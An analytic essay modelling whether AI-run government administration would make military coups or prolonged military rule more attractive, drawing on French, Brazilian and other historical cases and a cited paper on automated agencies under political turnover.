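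France shows why the chance of success can matter more than skill at governing. It was a rich industrial country whose officers had recent experience of civil administration, because the army had put even junior officers in charge of local government in Algeria. Some of them helped bring down the Fourth Republic in 1958, but parliament then voted Charles de Gaulle, a retired general, into office. When several generals rebelled against him in April 1961, many of their own conscripts resisted and the revolt collapsed within days, which a better economic plan would hardly have prevented.

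To see what AI might do, suppose that governing tolerably well requires adequate administration, investor confidence and public cooperation, and that *q* is the product of the chances of getting each one. The last column of the table assumes that the coup has an 80% chance of success.

| Situation | Administration | Investor confidence | Public cooperation | *q* | Expected value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
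| No AI | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.14 | −3.2 |
| AI improves administration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | −1.2 |
| Only confidence and cooperation improve | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.26 | −1.9 |
| All three improve | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | +1.7 |

In this example, AI more than doubles the officers' chance of governing well, but they are still better off staying in the barracks. Even perfect administration would raise *q* only to 0.36.

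The same numbers are also a reason to take AI seriously. If administration stayed at 0.4, complete confidence and cooperation would raise *q* only to 0.4, which is still too low. AI would therefore be decisive for officers who had the trust of investors and much of the public but lacked competent staff. Brazil's plotters in 1964 had considerable business and middle-class support, so a future army in their position might need only the staff.

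### What happens when the assumptions change

The result depends heavily on what officers expect to happen if they govern badly or do nothing. The next table holds the chance of success at 80% and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | *q* needed for a coup to be worthwhile | Would raising *q* from 0.14 to 0.32 change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.43 | No |
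| Officers who govern badly can leave safely (*E* = 0) | 0.20 | Yes |
| Officers profit even if they govern badly (*E* = 2) | Anything above 0 | No, they would already act |
| Officers expect a purge if they do nothing (barracks worth −4) | 0.07 | No, they would already act |
| Officers are content under civilian rule (barracks worth 2) | 0.61 | No |

An officer who expects to get rich in power, or who thinks the government is about to destroy the army, has reason to seize power even if he doesn't believe he can run an economy. Many Brazilian officers in 1964 feared mutiny and communism, so they may have been close to the case in the fourth row of the table. If so, they might have acted even if they had never attended the war college. AI matters most to officers who expect to leave safely if things go wrong, because better administration is then enough to make seizing power worth the risk.

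Multiplying the three chances assumes that each is essential and that none affects the others. If the chance of governing well instead equaled the lowest of the three, AI would raise it from 0.4 to 0.6, and the coup would become worthwhile. The three could also affect one another. A junta that paid pensions on time might win some cooperation and reassure some investors. If that raised the other two chances from 0.6 to 0.7, *q* would reach 0.44, just enough to justify a coup. But if officials replaced by AI joined the opposition and both chances fell to 0.5, *q* would be only 0.23.

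The probability of success may also depend on *q*, because a colonel is more likely to join a coup if he thinks the new government will work, and each colonel who joins makes success more likely. But with *q* at 0.32, the chance of success would have to be about 94% for the coup to be worthwhile. AI in the tax office would not raise it that far, though AI weapons or surveillance might in some countries.

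Finally, officers act on their own estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. A general who has watched an AI system draft a national budget in ten minutes may put his chance of governing well at 90% because he has forgotten about savers and strikers. His expected gain under the model would then be 5.3, when the true figure was a loss of 1.2. Janowitz's officers, who thought most problems had a simple solution, would be especially prone to this mistake. AI could therefore cause coups without making them more likely to succeed.

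### Staying in power

Officers who already govern no longer risk a failed coup, so they only compare the expected result of staying, *qG* + (1 − *q*)*E*, with what they would get by leaving. With the original numbers and a safe return to the barracks worth 0, staying is better if *q* is above about 0.29. Raising *q* from 0.14 to 0.32 is therefore enough to make staying the better choice, even though it was not enough to justify a coup.

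This suggests that AI administration would do more to prolong military rule than to start it. The difference does not depend on the exact numbers, because starting a coup adds a danger that better administration cannot remove, and officers in power have already survived it.

The terms on which officers leave matter just as much. If leaving means prison and is worth −4, they should stay however small their chance of governing well, so AI doesn't affect the decision. If leaving brings an amnesty and a continuing say over defence, worth 2, they should stay only if *q* is above 0.43. A civilian opposition could offset the effect of AI in this example by offering such terms, though an amnesty would unjustly leave killings and torture unpunished.

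Officers have also left power for reasons outside the model. *Civil-Military Relations and Democracy* (Stepan and Fitzpatrick, 1985) reports that at least five serving Brazilian generals and admirals complained about shrinking military budgets under military rule. They thought the armed forces could argue for money more effectively if they were not also the government. By American figures, Brazilian military spending fell from $2.4 billion in 1973 to $1.8 billion in 1981, at constant prices. The years in between included three of the best for growth under Geisel. High inflation makes the spending figures uncertain, but four other sets of data also show a decline over the 1970s.

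AI could strengthen or weaken that motive. Savings elsewhere in the government might pay for more weapons, which would make officers more content to stay in power. But a president who used AI to run the ministries would still have to refuse some of the armed forces' requests, and the officers could conclude that they would do better as a lobby than in government.

The model also treats the officers as one person, so it leaves out the disunity that Stepan and Fitzpatrick blame for the Argentine officers' departure after their defeat in 1982. Officers may leave power together to avoid a split, as in Geddes's game, even when the economy is doing well.

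### Inheriting AI or having to build it

AI systems already working in government could influence a careful decision to seize power, because officers can find out beforehand whether, for example, the tax office runs on AI. Officers could be much less certain of systems they would have to install after a coup, and those would mainly affect how long they stayed in power.

The early weeks are often the most dangerous for a new regime. The Kapp Putsch lasted less than five days, too short a time to connect an AI system to a reluctant central bank. In the model, officers who inherit working systems might start with administration at 0.9. Those who have to build them, perhaps during a strike, would start at 0.4 or lower and would have to survive until the new systems worked.

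*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) examines what happens when an elected government automates its offices and a ruler who wants to weaken democracy then takes over. Peterson notes that an agency built around AI would be far more obedient to such a ruler than one full of officials who might refuse orders or talk to a journalist. The paper is about changes of government in general and does not model coups.

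Peterson's main argument concerns the checks that surround such systems. Because AI can make mistakes that are hard to explain, governments require its decisions to pass standard legal and procedural tests. These tests expose obvious abuses, but they also let a new ruler submit one version of an order after another until a harmful version passes. In the model, the probability that the ruler finds such an order is

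1 − *e*^−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*).

Here *x* is the share of government work that goes through the system, *s* is how standardized the tests are, *μ*₀ is the danger without the system, and *η* is how easily insiders can exploit the system. With invented values of 0.1 for *μ*₀ and 1 for *η*, the probability is 17% when *x* and *s* are both 0.3, and 60% when both are 0.9.

This danger is greater under rulers who want to look lawful, because a junta that has suspended the constitution does not need to pass a legal test. Myanmar's officers made some effort to look lawful, and an army that had installed a friendly civilian president might do the same. Openly military rulers would benefit more from the obedient workforce.

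The paper also explains why this kind of risk could last, even if no minister intended to help the army. A government may automate quickly during a budget crisis for the savings, while independent reviewers and faster courts take years to set up. After the crisis, rebuilding the offices is expensive, so later governments may make only some of the necessary repairs.

Peterson proposes limiting how many versions of an order one office can test, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and making abuses quicker to reverse. A junta could abolish all three safeguards after a coup. Systems that obeyed only the lawful government would protect better against an open seizure of power. If they reduced the officers' chance of adequate administration to 0.1, *q* would fall to about 0.04. An automated state might then be harder to seize than one with clerks, unless soldiers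 could force somebody to change the controls.

### Better civilian government

Elected governments could use AI too, and probably sooner. If it helped them control inflation, deliver services and catch corruption, officers would have fewer pretexts for a coup and find fewer civilians willing to support one. Recessions make coup attempts considerably more likely, at least in autocracies, so even modestly better economic management could prevent some.

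This effect could outweigh the help AI gave to plotters. If good civilian government made life in the barracks worth 2 to the officers instead of 0, they would need *q* above 0.61 at an 80% chance of success. That is more than the 0.58 they would have with AI administration and improved confidence and cooperation combined. A popular government would also reduce the coup's chance of success, which would raise the required *q* further.

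Stepan's account gives this argument some support. Brazilian officers had returned power to civilians until they stopped believing that civilians could resolve a crisis. A government that had kept prices under control in the early 1960s might have preserved that belief. But a divided congress and bitter disputes over land and wages hurt Goulart more than a shortage of good economists did, and any effective policy in those disputes would have angered somebody.

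AI could even make such disputes look less excusable to officers. The staff-school officers of 1964 thought that civilian politicians were unwilling to do what the economy needed. If congress had rejected a detailed recovery plan from an AI system, those officers could have cited the plan to anyone who still defended congress. The politicians might have had good reasons to reject it, such as its effect on the poor, but officers who regarded the economy as a technical problem would probably not have accepted those reasons.
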